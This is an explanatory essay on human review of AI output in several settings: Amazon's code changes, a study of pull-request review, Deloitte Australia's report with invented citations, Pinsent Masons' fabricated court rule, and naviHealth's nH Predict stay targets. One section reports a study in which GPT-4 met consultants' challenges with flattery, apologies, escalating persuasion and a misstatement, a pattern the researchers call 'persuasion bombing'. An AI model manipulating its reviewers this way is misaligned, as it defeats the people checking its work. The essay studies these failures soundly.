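There is evidence that Treadwell wanted more scrutiny of some kind. Roytburg adds that the Financial Times saw two versions of the meeting document, and that the later one no longer mentioned AI-assisted changes. According to documents obtained by CNBC, Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon says the Financial Times corrected some of its original claims. The sign-off rule has been both reported and denied, so it would be wrong to cite it as Amazon's policy.

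Amazon's own version is still useful evidence about human oversight. In that version, the AI's advice could affect the website only if an engineer acted on it, and the engineer did. Requiring a senior engineer's approval as well would have helped only if the senior engineer knew that the wiki page was out of date or took the time to check. A rule limited to AI-written code would not have covered the incident.

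Amazon had already blamed user error in February, when it disputed a report that its coding agent Kiro had caused an outage in its cloud business. Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes its explanation: "user error — specifically misconfigured access controls — not AI". User error may be an accurate description in both cases. But an engineer who takes the blame for following a tool that her employer urges her to use is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, even though in March Amazon also found fault with its own systems.

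A sign-off rule would also move work to senior engineers. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, though Roytburg describes the first 14,000 as mostly middle managers. Neither she nor Rogelberg says how many changes each senior engineer would have had to check.

### What happened to review when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does give figures on reviewers' workload at another company, an unnamed mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before the author merges it into the shared code.

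The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. Its developers were by then much like Microsoft's "agent bosses", directing software that wrote most of the code.

Each active developer opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month, they estimated a 1.46-fold increase. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it didn't limit spending on AI tools.

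For the reviewers, it was the total that mattered. The company's volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The load per reviewer therefore doubled, and the company changed how it reviewed:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a human | 89% | 68% |
| Review with a comment written by a human | about 39% | about 21% |
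| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged into the shared code | 91% | 85% |

These percentages understate the change because the later one applies to a much larger total. If the percentages and the growth in volume share a baseline, then for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it later handled about 310. The number with no human review would have risen from 11 to about 99, or roughly ninefold.

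Where people still reviewed changes, they also commented on a smaller share of them. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. A silent approval doesn't prove rubber-stamping, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to add. People also left about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on comparable changes by the same author, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge or a rejection. So some reviewers were evidently paying attention, but there wasn't enough attention for every change.

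The company cleared some of its backlog by sending changes through AI review and automatic approval, which it began doing late in the study. Changes that received a human comment remained slower than before. The slowest tenth of them took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge. The company's official measure of success, the number of merged pull requests, did not reflect any of this.

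### Two readings of a flat revert rate

If less human review had let in more bad code, engineers might have had to undo more changes. He and colleagues found that these reversals, known as reverts, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. They also call the merge rate "essentially flat", although it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of changes not merged rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more changes, or developers may have abandoned more attempts because AI had made them easy to produce.

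On the favourable reading, the company lost little by giving up some human review. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or people may not have been catching much. Developers' later work also supports this reading. After merging an AI-written change, they were somewhat more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code within a week, but the increase for new features there was almost as large. They seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs.

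The less favourable reading is that the number of reverts may understate the number of faults. Engineers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change rather than patch it. With fewer people reading the code, some faults may go unnoticed for longer, and engineers may patch others. At the usage levels of April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that AI adoption had raised bug fixes per developer to 2.6 times their earlier number, against 1.8 times for pull requests overall. They had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether those fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced.

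He and his colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they can't rule out problems that appear more slowly, such as code that is harder to maintain. That seems right. The flat revert rate is decent evidence against a wave of obvious failures, which engineers would have noticed and undone. It is much weaker evidence that human review had become unnecessary, because people have to find a fault before they can revert the change that caused it.

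### How much time is left for each change

A simple calculation shows what a doubled load does to a reviewer. The figures for her day are invented for illustration and don't come from the company. Suppose she has six hours for review and receives 20 changes. She can spend 18 minutes on each. If volume rises to 2.09 times its earlier level and she gets no help, she receives about 42 changes and has a little under nine minutes for each. (Using the study's figure for the load per reviewer, which doubled, gives exactly nine.)

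The median pull request at the company that He and colleagues studied also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. If the reviewer's changes grew in the same way, her time per line would fall from about 31 seconds to between eight and nine. She could keep up by skimming, working longer or approving some changes unread, and the record would show 42 approvals in each case.

This problem is worse for McKinsey's supervisors because their agents can work around the clock. That is why McKinsey doesn't want supervisors to read the agents' work line by line.

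### Reviewing by risk or by sample

A manager could fairly reply that reviewers have better uses for their time than reading every change. Automated tests can run on every change, while people concentrate on those that could do the most damage and read a random sample of the rest. Amazon's "controlled friction" for the most critical parts of its shop would be an example of review by risk, and Microsoft expects agents in some departments to need oversight only for "high-stakes or nuanced decisions". He and colleagues also recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go live without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

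Suppose eight of the 42 changes in the example affect payments. The reviewer could spend four of her six hours on those, at half an hour each, and the other two hours on six changes picked at random from the remaining 34, at 20 minutes each. The last 28 would go live after automated tests alone. She would read the riskiest changes more carefully than she did when there were only 20 changes in total, which is probably a better use of her time than spending nine minutes on each change.

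Unlike the payment reviews, the sample gives the company a rough estimate of how often low-risk changes are faulty, but only after a while. After 17 working days she would have read about 100 of these changes. If she found no serious fault in any of them, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. At 34 low-risk changes a day, that would be about one faulty change every day, and she would catch only some of them. This estimate assumes that she recognises every fault in the changes she reads.

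Review by risk depends on somebody sorting the changes correctly. Amazon's incident involved advice from an outdated page, and a sorting rule based on which code a change affects might have missed that. Tests have a similar limit, because they check only for failures that someone thought of. He and his colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate the AI reviewers that have taken over so much of the work. Review also spreads knowledge of the code among the people who must repair it later, which a passing test does not do.

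Given these limits, the manager's reply is a good one. But the company can no longer say that a human checked each change. It can say that a person reads every change to the payment system and about one in six of the others, and that a named manager decided which changes to leave to the tests. This claim is more modest but more useful to customers and auditors, who could ask whether the right changes are being left to the tests. The company that He and colleagues studied could have said "humans review our code" both before and after its review process changed. At the end, that would have been true of 68% of its pull requests, or about 21% if review means that somebody wrote a comment.

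Lenders would find this harder than software companies do. Engineers can often undo a bad change within hours, and shoppers who couldn't check out can come back the next day. A bank that reviews a sample of its refusals will learn its error rate, but an applicant it wrongly refused still goes without a loan if her file wasn't in the sample.

### The five questions

1. Whom does the organisation name? Microsoft makes everyone an agent boss, and McKinsey wants at least one responsible role in each domain. Many workers have less than that. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* cites a 2025 survey by the software company Asana, in which a third of 2,025 office workers in the US and the UK didn't know whom to contact about a problem with AI. An article on SiliconANGLE proposes a stricter standard, under which every agent has an individual owner, "the named person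 the organization calls at 2 a.m."

2. What can that person see? A code reviewer can read the whole change, which is more than a credit officer with only a score has. McKinsey's supervisor sees overall results and outliers. The Amazon engineer could read the AI tool's advice but evidently didn't realise that it came from an outdated page.

3. How much time does that person have? Microsoft leaves the ratio to each company. McKinsey's figure of 10 to 50 agents per person says nothing about how many decisions those agents make. A software company could work out the number of changes per reviewer from records it already keeps, and publish it.

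4. Can that person stop the action? A code reviewer can withhold approval before a change goes live, unless the company has switched to automatic approval. A supervisor above the loop can rewrite the policy or switch off the agent, but by then it may have sent out a morning's worth of refusals.

5. Who bears the consequences when the decision is wrong? Rich Isenberg, a McKinsey partner, calls an agent's autonomy "a transfer of decision rights" in the description of the podcast episode McKinsey's *Trust in the age of agents*, and says the question becomes who is accountable when the system acts. McKinsey's general answer is "humans". In Amazon's case, shoppers had to put up with the outages, whatever the cause. For the one incident that involved an AI tool, the company accepted that its systems had let an error spread, but it still called the error the user's.

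## Deloitte Australia: a report that passed human review

By April 2026, the software company in the previous section handled about a third of its changes without human review. At Deloitte Australia, part of the global accounting and consulting firm, people did review the work. In July 2025 the firm gave the Australian government a report prepared partly with generative AI. By Deloitte's account, its staff had reviewed the AI's output, and an official at the client had gone through the footnotes. The report still cited books that did not exist and attributed words to a court judgment that did not contain them.

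### What the government bought

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs the Targeted Compliance Framework, which uses an IT system to automatically penalise jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. In December 2024 the department commissioned Deloitte to check the system against the law and the department's own policy, in effect paying Deloitte to be the human check on a machine. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) puts the contract at A$439,000. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, found widespread problems, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*.

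Emails that DEWR later released under freedom-of-information law show that at 12:01 pm on Tuesday 1 July, an official proposed that the department send comments by the end of Wednesday, Deloitte deal with edits and formatting on Thursday, and the final report arrive on Friday. Deloitte confirmed the date 53 minutes later. The official also listed 12 "initial formatting issues" with the footnotes and references, nine about broken links and three about page numbers.

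One of the broken links was in footnote 47. Footnote 48 of the final report cites *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*, supposedly a 2021 book by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who never wrote it. The citation had no link, so someone testing links would have missed it.

### How the errors came out

Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, identified the errors as "hallucinations", the usual term for false information that an AI model generates. On 22 August a journalist from the Australian Financial Review questioned the department and Deloitte. Burton Crawford had confirmed that two of the books attributed to her did not exist. The report cited one of them six times, each time with different page numbers. An article by Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist, and one by Terry Carney had the wrong title.

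Five days later the journalist asked about a quotation that the report attributed to "Justice Davis" in *Amato*. This Federal Court case was about "robodebt", a scheme in which the government used automated calculations to claim welfare debts. The judge's name is Davies, and the orders in the case contain neither the quotation nor the numbered paragraphs that the report cited for it. According to the invented passage, officials may not reduce a person's entitlements because of "an assumption unsupported by evidence".

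Deloitte's first explanation was wrong. In a press statement drafted on 22 August, the firm said that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". That evening, it told the department in a letter that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list, but it later had to revise the summary of *Amato* in the body of the report.

In an annex to the letter, Deloitte proposed replacing all six citations of the invented book with one chapter that Burton Crawford had co-written, without giving page numbers. It proposed replacing the invented article on social security attributed to Adams with a real one about the structure of Australia's information regulator, and added a second source by other scholars. Deloitte insisted that the text could stay as it was despite the change in sources, which suggests that whoever wrote those passages had not relied on the sources originally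 cited.

The department then went through the references one by one. Officials marked roughly a third of about 140 entries in the final report for review. Some faults were trivial, such as a missing co-author or an outdated edition, but officials could not find about a dozen of the cited works. They also seem to have missed errors, since they accepted as accurate citations that placed the same article by Carney in a different journal in each of Deloitte's two documents.

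### What Deloitte disclosed and repaid

Deloitte gave a fuller account on 2 September, in a letter that the Department of Finance has since released. DEWR had agreed to let Deloitte analyse the computer code with a tool based on an OpenAI model, on the department's own systems. Just before delivering the report, Deloitte's team had also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house AI system, for two tasks that Deloitte called "publishing related". These were to shorten a summary of *Amato* and to "complete and format" the citations. For the citations, the team supplied a source list, the draft citations and an instruction to follow a style guide.

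Completing a citation, unlike formatting one, may mean adding details that are missing. A language model fills them in with text that is likely to come next, so it can produce a title, a publisher and a page range that look right even if no such book was ever published.

Deloitte wrote that it had trained everyone on the team to check AI output against source materials. It said that staff had reviewed the output before using it, and that "while this review corrected some errors, not all were identified".

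The firm also told the Department of Finance that it had informed DEWR of the cause of the errors. DEWR's deputy secretary disputed this in a letter of 8 September, which DEWR has released. She wrote that Deloitte had apologised immediately for badly transcribed citations but had never told the department that AI was the cause. She added that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and she asked for the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, a little over a fifth of the contract. The department confirmed in October that Deloitte would repay the instalment.

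Deloitte's Chief Risk Officer directed a further review, and the department posted a corrected report on 3 October. According to Region, the new version corrected more than a dozen errors and appeared as much of the country headed into a long weekend. Its methodology section now disclosed the AI tool that DEWR had approved for analysing code. HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* points out that the section mentioned only that tool, so it omitted the use of AI that Deloitte itself had linked to the false citations. The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

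Deloitte maintained in its updated *Statement of Assurance* (2025) that the corrections did not affect its findings. That may be true of its findings about the IT system, since the team had examined the code, interviewed people and read internal documents. The claim is harder to accept for the passages on law and regulation, because the missing works were supposed to be their evidence.

### What Deloitte said about human review

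While this was happening, Deloitte was boasting about its wide use of AI and stressing that humans must always review what AI produces, according to the Australian Financial Review article *Deloitte AI report* (2025). By its own account, Deloitte had followed that advice, but the review had failed. Deloitte could truthfully have told the department that there was a human in the loop, in the loose sense in which most companies use the phrase. Changing the phrase to "human in the lead" would not have helped the reviewer notice the missing books.

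There is less evidence about what Deloitte changed afterwards. In its letters, the firm described corrections to the two documents but no new way of checking. BABL AI's *Deloitte Report for Canberra Questioned Over Suspected AI-Generated Quote* says the firm was "reportedly" tightening its quality checks and reconsidering its guidance on AI in client work. This is weak evidence that its reviewers now work differently.

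### Which check failed

Blaming the errors on the lack of a human in the loop doesn't specify whether nobody checked the citations, somebody checked the wrong things, or the checker had too little time or no access to the sources. Each of these faults needs a different remedy.

The department's email of 1 July shows that at least one person outside Deloitte examined the report's footnotes three days before delivery. Deloitte said that its own staff reviewed the output, but it had an obvious interest in saying so and named no reviewer.

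The email is also the best evidence that people checked the wrong things. The official tested links and page numbers, and Deloitte had given its AI tools a task that was largely about style. A reviewer who compared the result with the style guide, without searching for the cited books, would have found little to correct, because a citation to an invented book can be perfectly formatted.

Even visible clues went unnoticed. Two web addresses in the footnotes ended in a jumble of plus signs, numbers and repeated site names, which ChatGPT's source labels can leave behind when someone copies its text. When officials later audited the references, they marked one of those two footnotes as accurate.

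The argument that reviewers lacked the sources to catch the errors is weak. Rudge spotted them without Deloitte's files, and DEWR's officials checked most of the references against public websites. Deloitte's staff also had the list of sources they had given the AI tools. If that list was correct, anyone who compared it with the finished citations could have seen that the invented books weren't on it. If the invented books were already on the list, they had entered the work earlier than Deloitte's letter implies. Deloitte hasn't said which happened.

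Whether the reviewers had enough time is harder to judge. Three days is a tight schedule, and Deloitte has not published how many hours its staff spent on review. Assuming three minutes per reference, one person could have looked up all 140 or so in about seven hours. Confirming that each source supported the sentence that cited it would have taken much longer. Deloitte also accepted the delivery date within the hour. The schedule could explain a shallow review of the argument, but it doesn't fully explain why nobody noticed that a cited book didn't exist.

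Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that firms should review AI's work as if an intern or a new employee had prepared it. This is sensible advice about effort, but it could mislead a reviewer about what to look for. Someone used to correcting interns' misspelled names and misread cases may never think to check that a source exists, because interns rarely make up a book and cite six different page ranges from it.

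### Asking the model to defend its answer

A reviewer with doubts about an AI's answer might simply ask the AI. A study led by Steven Randazzo, with colleagues at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Warwick, followed consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) who did this. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes the set-up. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers recorded 4,339 prompts and concentrated on 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's answers. (BCG employees in the wider study numbered 244, the figure that Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives.)

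When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics and analysis to support it. When they persisted, its replies contained apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but kept the original conclusion. If they still objected, the replies combined more kinds of appeal, from claims of credibility to talk of "we", until the exchange resembled a sales pitch. One reply included an apology for the "confusion" and then a statement that the consultant had not supplied any financial data. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". The training provider Skills4Good AI reports that there were 132 validation attempts and that the model escalated every time.

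These results describe the model's behaviour better than its effect on people, since they don't measure how often consultants dropped a sound objection. Holding to an answer under challenge is also the right response when the answer is correct. A model that agreed with every objection would be no more useful to a reviewer, because its agreement would not be evidence of anything either.

The study undermines checks that take place inside the chat, but the researchers themselves recommend checking facts elsewhere. One of them, Hila Lifshitz, therefore went too far in telling Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". The researchers also suggest using separate AI "judge agents" to criticise the first model's output, much like McKinsey's "critic agents". Checking Deloitte's citations against a library catalogue would have been cheaper, and persuasive writing by the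 model could not have changed the catalogue's contents.

### Cognitive surrender

Most reviewers probably don't question the AI's answer at all. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and letting it replace one's own reasoning. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and keeps control of the rest. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, including a small supplementary sample.

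Participants solved seven short puzzles designed to have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with access to AI could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the intuitive wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident explanation.

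In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the assistant. People working alone got 45.8% of the answers right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right on puzzles where it was correct and 31.5% on puzzles where it was wrong, although they consulted it only about half the time. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone.

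The next two experiments tested possible remedies. One compared unlimited time with a limit of 30 seconds a puzzle. The other offered 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and immediately told participants whether they were right. The table shows how often participants who got a wrong answer from the assistant used that answer.

| Condition | Wrong AI answers that people followed |
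|---|---|
| First experiment, no time limit | 80% |
| Time experiment, no limit | 75% |
| Time experiment, 30 seconds | 72% |
| Reward experiment, no reward or feedback | 80% |
| Reward experiment, payment and feedback | 58% |

The time limit made people less accurate overall but not noticeably more likely to follow bad advice. People with no time limit still followed bad advice in about three cases out of four. If reviewers behave the same way, another week would have helped Deloitte's staff only if they had spent it looking things up. Payment and feedback together raised the rate at which people rejected wrong answers from 20% to 42%, but Shaw and Nave did not test the two separately. Feedback of this kind is also hard to reproduce at work, where a reviewer may not learn for months, or ever, that she approved an error.

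The percentages in the table exaggerate the assistant's influence. People who consulted it may have been those who were stuck, and its wrong answers were ones people tend to give anyway. The random comparison in the first experiment is a fairer measure. There, a wrong assistant lowered participants' accuracy by about 14 percentage points and a correct one raised it by about 25. On those figures, people would do better with the assistant than without it if it was right more than about 36% of the time, assuming they used it in the same way.

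Shaw and Nave accept that following a good assistant can therefore be sensible. But an organisation employs a reviewer to catch the assistant's mistakes. The experiments also don't distinguish people who thought hard and found the explanation convincing from people who had stopped thinking.

Both studies used older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so newer ones may respond differently to a challenge. Shaw and Nave's second and third experiments reproduced the first result, but the same team ran them with the same puzzles. Other research found similar problems. Wrong AI ratings misled the experienced radiologists in the 2023 mammogram experiment, and a meta-analysis covered in a later section found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. But reviewing a report is different from solving a puzzle. A reviewer whose job is to find errors might be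 more suspicious, or might relax because the pages look finished.

### Pinsent Masons: a profession with an answer

In May 2026 the High Court in London dealt with a similar failure at Pinsent Masons, an international law firm. The case was a routine application to transfer a batch of insolvency matters, which judges almost always decide without a hearing. Mullen (2026), in *Re an Office-Holder; Cork v Smith*, explains that he called a hearing because two letters from the firm contained misleading statements.

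UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026) describes a junior lawyer who used AI to research a point of insolvency law. The AI generated the text of a rule that did not exist. After the judge queried the reference, the firm sent a letter of explanation. According to the Law Gazette, the lawyer had used AI for the letter too, and it was also wrong. The judge said the lawyer seemed to have "almost entirely outsourced the thinking process".

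The chat transcript includes a statement that the tool was "not fully confident" of the exact wording and advice to verify the text before submitting anything, AI Directory reports. The junior lawyer used the text anyway, which shows that a warning isn't enough if nobody acts on it. The two supervisors said they didn't know that the lawyer had used AI, so they had no chance to act on the warning.

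Solicitors owe a duty to the court whatever tools they use, so the court could decide who was accountable without a theory of human oversight. According to SCC Online's *Verify Before You File*, the judge found that the junior lawyer had shown a serious lack of care, but he found no dishonesty. He left the junior anonymous but named the partner and the solicitor who had failed to supervise properly, and said his ruling should serve as a "public admonishment" of them and the firm. Much of the blame went to the people whose job was to check, unlike in Elish's moral crumple zone.

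City AM's *Top City law firm slammed for ‘misleading’ AI letters sent to court* reports that Pinsent Masons apologised, promised stronger oversight and referred itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. The regulator said it was considering what to do. These rules did not prevent the error, but they established who had to explain it, which DEWR had to work out through letters and a contract.

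### The five questions

1. Whom does the organisation name? Deloitte did not identify the people who reviewed the citations before publication. It named a post, its Chief Risk Officer, only for the review that followed the press enquiry. In the Pinsent Masons case, the judge named the supervisors himself.

2. What can that person see? Deloitte's reviewers had a source list and could have searched public catalogues. DEWR's official could see the footnotes but, by the department's account, Deloitte had not told it that AI had helped to write them. Pinsent Masons' supervisors were equally unaware. A reviewer who doesn't know that AI completed a citation has less reason to check that the source exists.

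3. How much time does that person have? The final timetable ran from Tuesday to Friday. Deloitte has given no figure for the hours its staff spent on review. Looking up every source would have taken roughly a day, and comparing each one with the text considerably longer.

4. Can that person stop the action? Deloitte could have asked for a later date, and the department could have delayed publication. The record doesn't show whether a junior reviewer at Deloitte could have held up a report that a partner had promised for Friday.

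5. Who bears the consequences when the decision is wrong? Deloitte gave up about a fifth of its fee and suffered some embarrassment. The department had to replace the report twice, and scholars found their names on work they had never written. Jobseekers had the most at stake, since they depended on the review to show whether a machine was penalising them lawfully, and the refund went to the department.

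## nH Predict: doctors sign, an algorithm estimates

Deloitte's reviewers missed errors, but the record contains no evidence that the firm rewarded them for agreeing with the AI. At naviHealth, an American company that manages patients' care for health insurers, some staff had performance targets based on an algorithm called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth Group, which has owned naviHealth since 2020, says that a doctor makes any decision to stop paying for a patient's stay. Patients and their families are suing the company in a federal court in Minnesota because they believe the algorithm made the decision.

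### From a database to a discharge date

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older people and some people with disabilities. Under the traditional scheme, patients who have spent three days in hospital can typically get up to 100 days in a nursing home if they need daily skilled care. Millions instead choose Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits. These insurers, or firms they hire such as naviHealth, review a patient's case during the stay and can end payment.

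In a series for the medical news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) described how nH Predict is used in that review. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist employed by naviHealth, enters the patient's diagnosis and other medical problems, then answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon and how much help they need to get to the toilet. The software finds similar cases in a database of six million earlier patients and produces an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, the process took a few minutes and the estimated stay was 17 days.

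Several former employees said the tool helped them understand what care a patient was likely to need. But the estimate is based on an average, so patients who are sicker than the people they are matched with tend to need longer stays than it predicts. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that some people leave nursing homes because they can't afford to stay. In the database of earlier stays, such a patient could look like someone who recovered quickly. When the articles appeared, naviHealth had published no study of the estimates' accuracy.

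The case manager follows the patient's progress and can approve more days. If she thinks payment should end, she sends the case to a medical director, a doctor who also works for naviHealth and makes the final decision. The patient can appeal a denial to an outside contractor that settles these disputes for Medicare, and later to a judge. The later stages can take months, during which the patient must pay for the care or go without it.

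On paper, this is a human in the loop in the strict sense, with two qualified people between the estimate and the denial.

### Frances Walter's 16.6 days

In June 2019 Frances Walter, aged 85, was in a Wisconsin nursing home with a shattered left shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. The nH Predict algorithm estimated she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer stopped paying because it had concluded that she could return to the apartment where she lived alone. Her medical notes from that month show that her pain was at the top of the scale and that she could not dress, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help.

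Records obtained by Ross and Herman show that a doctor had considered Walter's case. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate while asserting that she had recovered enough to lose her coverage. The estimate could not support that conclusion, because it described how long other people had stayed. Someone had to examine Walter or read her notes to find out whether she could, for example, dress herself.

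More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of treatment. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. She died in December 2022.

Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealth. Security Health Plan had hired naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought only in May 2020, in a deal valued at $2.5 billion. In June 2019 naviHealth wasn't yet managing this kind of care for UnitedHealth's own plans; it began in July, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Walter's case is good evidence of how a doctor can rely on the estimate, but it isn't evidence about UnitedHealth's conduct.

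Dolores Millam, whom UnitedHealthcare insured, broke her leg in the summer of 2020, and her doctor ordered her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days, until about 18 August. A couple of days later she learned that payment had ended, although staff were still moving her with a mechanical lift. An outside reviewer upheld the denial. In November a judge ruled that the insurer had given no good reason for it and should pay for her treatment in full. Her bill had reached almost $40,000. UnitedHealthcare declined to discuss her care, citing privacy rules.

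### Targets of 3% and then 1%

Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that in 2022 naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. For 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The company calculated the figure across a case manager's patients, so if nH Predict projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, together they could stay for 101 days at most.

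That leaves little room for disagreement. One case manager in the articles had 27 patients. If each had an estimate of 17 days (the real estimates would have varied), the total would be 459 days. A 3% margin would allow almost 14 extra days across all 27 patients, and a 1% margin would allow fewer than five. With the 1% margin, one patient who needed another week would put the case manager over the limit unless others left early.

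The change from 3% to 1% may exaggerate how much stricter the target became, because the 2023 figure included "short stays", such as when a patient soon returned to hospital, while the 2022 document didn't mention them. Short stays lower the total and make the target easier to meet, so a patient who was rushed back to hospital would have improved the case manager's figures.

Former employees said missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and filing documents late. She blamed the late filing on her caseload.

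### How independent review can disappear

Suppose the algorithm estimates 17 days for one of those 27 patients, and on the 15th day his case manager thinks he needs another week. She has the authority to approve it, but she would then miss the target for her whole caseload and might have to explain herself to a supervisor. If she recommends a denial instead, she stays within the target, and someone else formally makes the decision.

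The medical director then receives a file from a colleague who had a reason to agree with the estimate and who scheduled her review around the date it set. Even if he reads every page, he may see a weaker case for a longer stay than she saw at the bedside. Her recommendation and his signature are both genuine, but neither person has independently tested the estimate.

Former employees told Ross and Herman that naviHealth refused most requests to extend a stay, and that managers questioned whether employees who made repeated requests needed retraining. In 2021 staff complained that doctors were ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one of the doctors "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said it was unaware of the complaints and that it trained its doctors to read all the documents in a case.

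A training document also prepared case managers for arguments with nursing homes. If a nurse said that a patient wasn't safe to leave, the case manager could reply that the projection was based on similar patients around the country, and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" That question makes the estimate the default, and the nursing home has to prove that the patient is an exception. A spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence that would justify a longer stay.

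Most of this testimony comes from a few former employees, many of them anonymous. The targets in the documents applied to case managers, and Ross and Herman did not report a similar target for the doctors. The doctors' independence could still suffer, because they relied on files the case managers had prepared.

Such a target also makes it harder to learn whether the algorithm is any good. Even without a target, close agreement between staff and an algorithm is weak evidence that the algorithm is good, as with the Spanish police and VioGén. NaviHealth's staff also had a reason to agree even when they thought the estimate was wrong. If the company added the resulting stays to its database, those stays could make later estimates look accurate too. NaviHealth said the database included other Medicare Advantage members but would not give its exact sources.

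Insurers have a legitimate reason to compare stays with a forecast. For decades some nursing homes made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, and most people would rather recover at home, where the risk of infection is lower. A large gap between the forecast and the actual stay is worth investigating, provided managers are as ready to doubt the forecast as they are to doubt the employee. They would also need to look at how many patients went back to hospital and how many denials were overturned on appeal. NaviHealth tracked appeals, but Lynch said her supervisor counted them against her.

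### UnitedHealth's account

UnitedHealth rejects the claim that naviHealth uses the tool to deny care or gives employees an incentive to do so. It told Ross and Herman that "adverse coverage decisions are made by medical directors", who apply Medicare's criteria, and that neither a tool nor a goal tied to a single measure determines those decisions. It described nH Predict as a guide that helps naviHealth tell families and carers what help a patient may need in the nursing home and afterwards. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only".

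The company did not deny that the 1% target existed. A spokesperson said it was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. If case managers missed the target, supervisors would look more closely at why, but would not apply it to an individual patient's care or judge an employee by it alone.

In court, UnitedHealth Group has described the division of work in more detail. Case managers, whom it calls care coordinators, may approve care but may not deny it. Any case that could end in a denial goes to a licensed physician, who reviews the patient's clinical information. New medical directors get eight to twelve weeks of training. In early 2026, naviHealth had about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 medical directors.

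This design is sensible because the decision that can hurt the patient requires a second, more qualified person. It also fits the position of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates these plans. CMS told Ross and Herman that an insurer could use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient would stay, but could not end payment on the prediction alone, and that a clinician had to reassess the patient first. Since January 2024, CMS rules have explicitly required insurers to base decisions on each patient's circumstances.

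But the company's account mostly describes who has authority, and its critics doubt that the staff were free to exercise it. The staffing figures work out to one doctor for about 16 coordinators. They don't show how many cases a doctor decides in a day, or how often a doctor rejects a recommendation to stop paying.

### What happens when patients object

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a review by the US health department's inspector general, provides some evidence about the doctors' decisions. In June 2024 naviHealth denied 14% of requests for nursing home admission. The insurers reversed 97% of the denials that patients or their doctors appealed.

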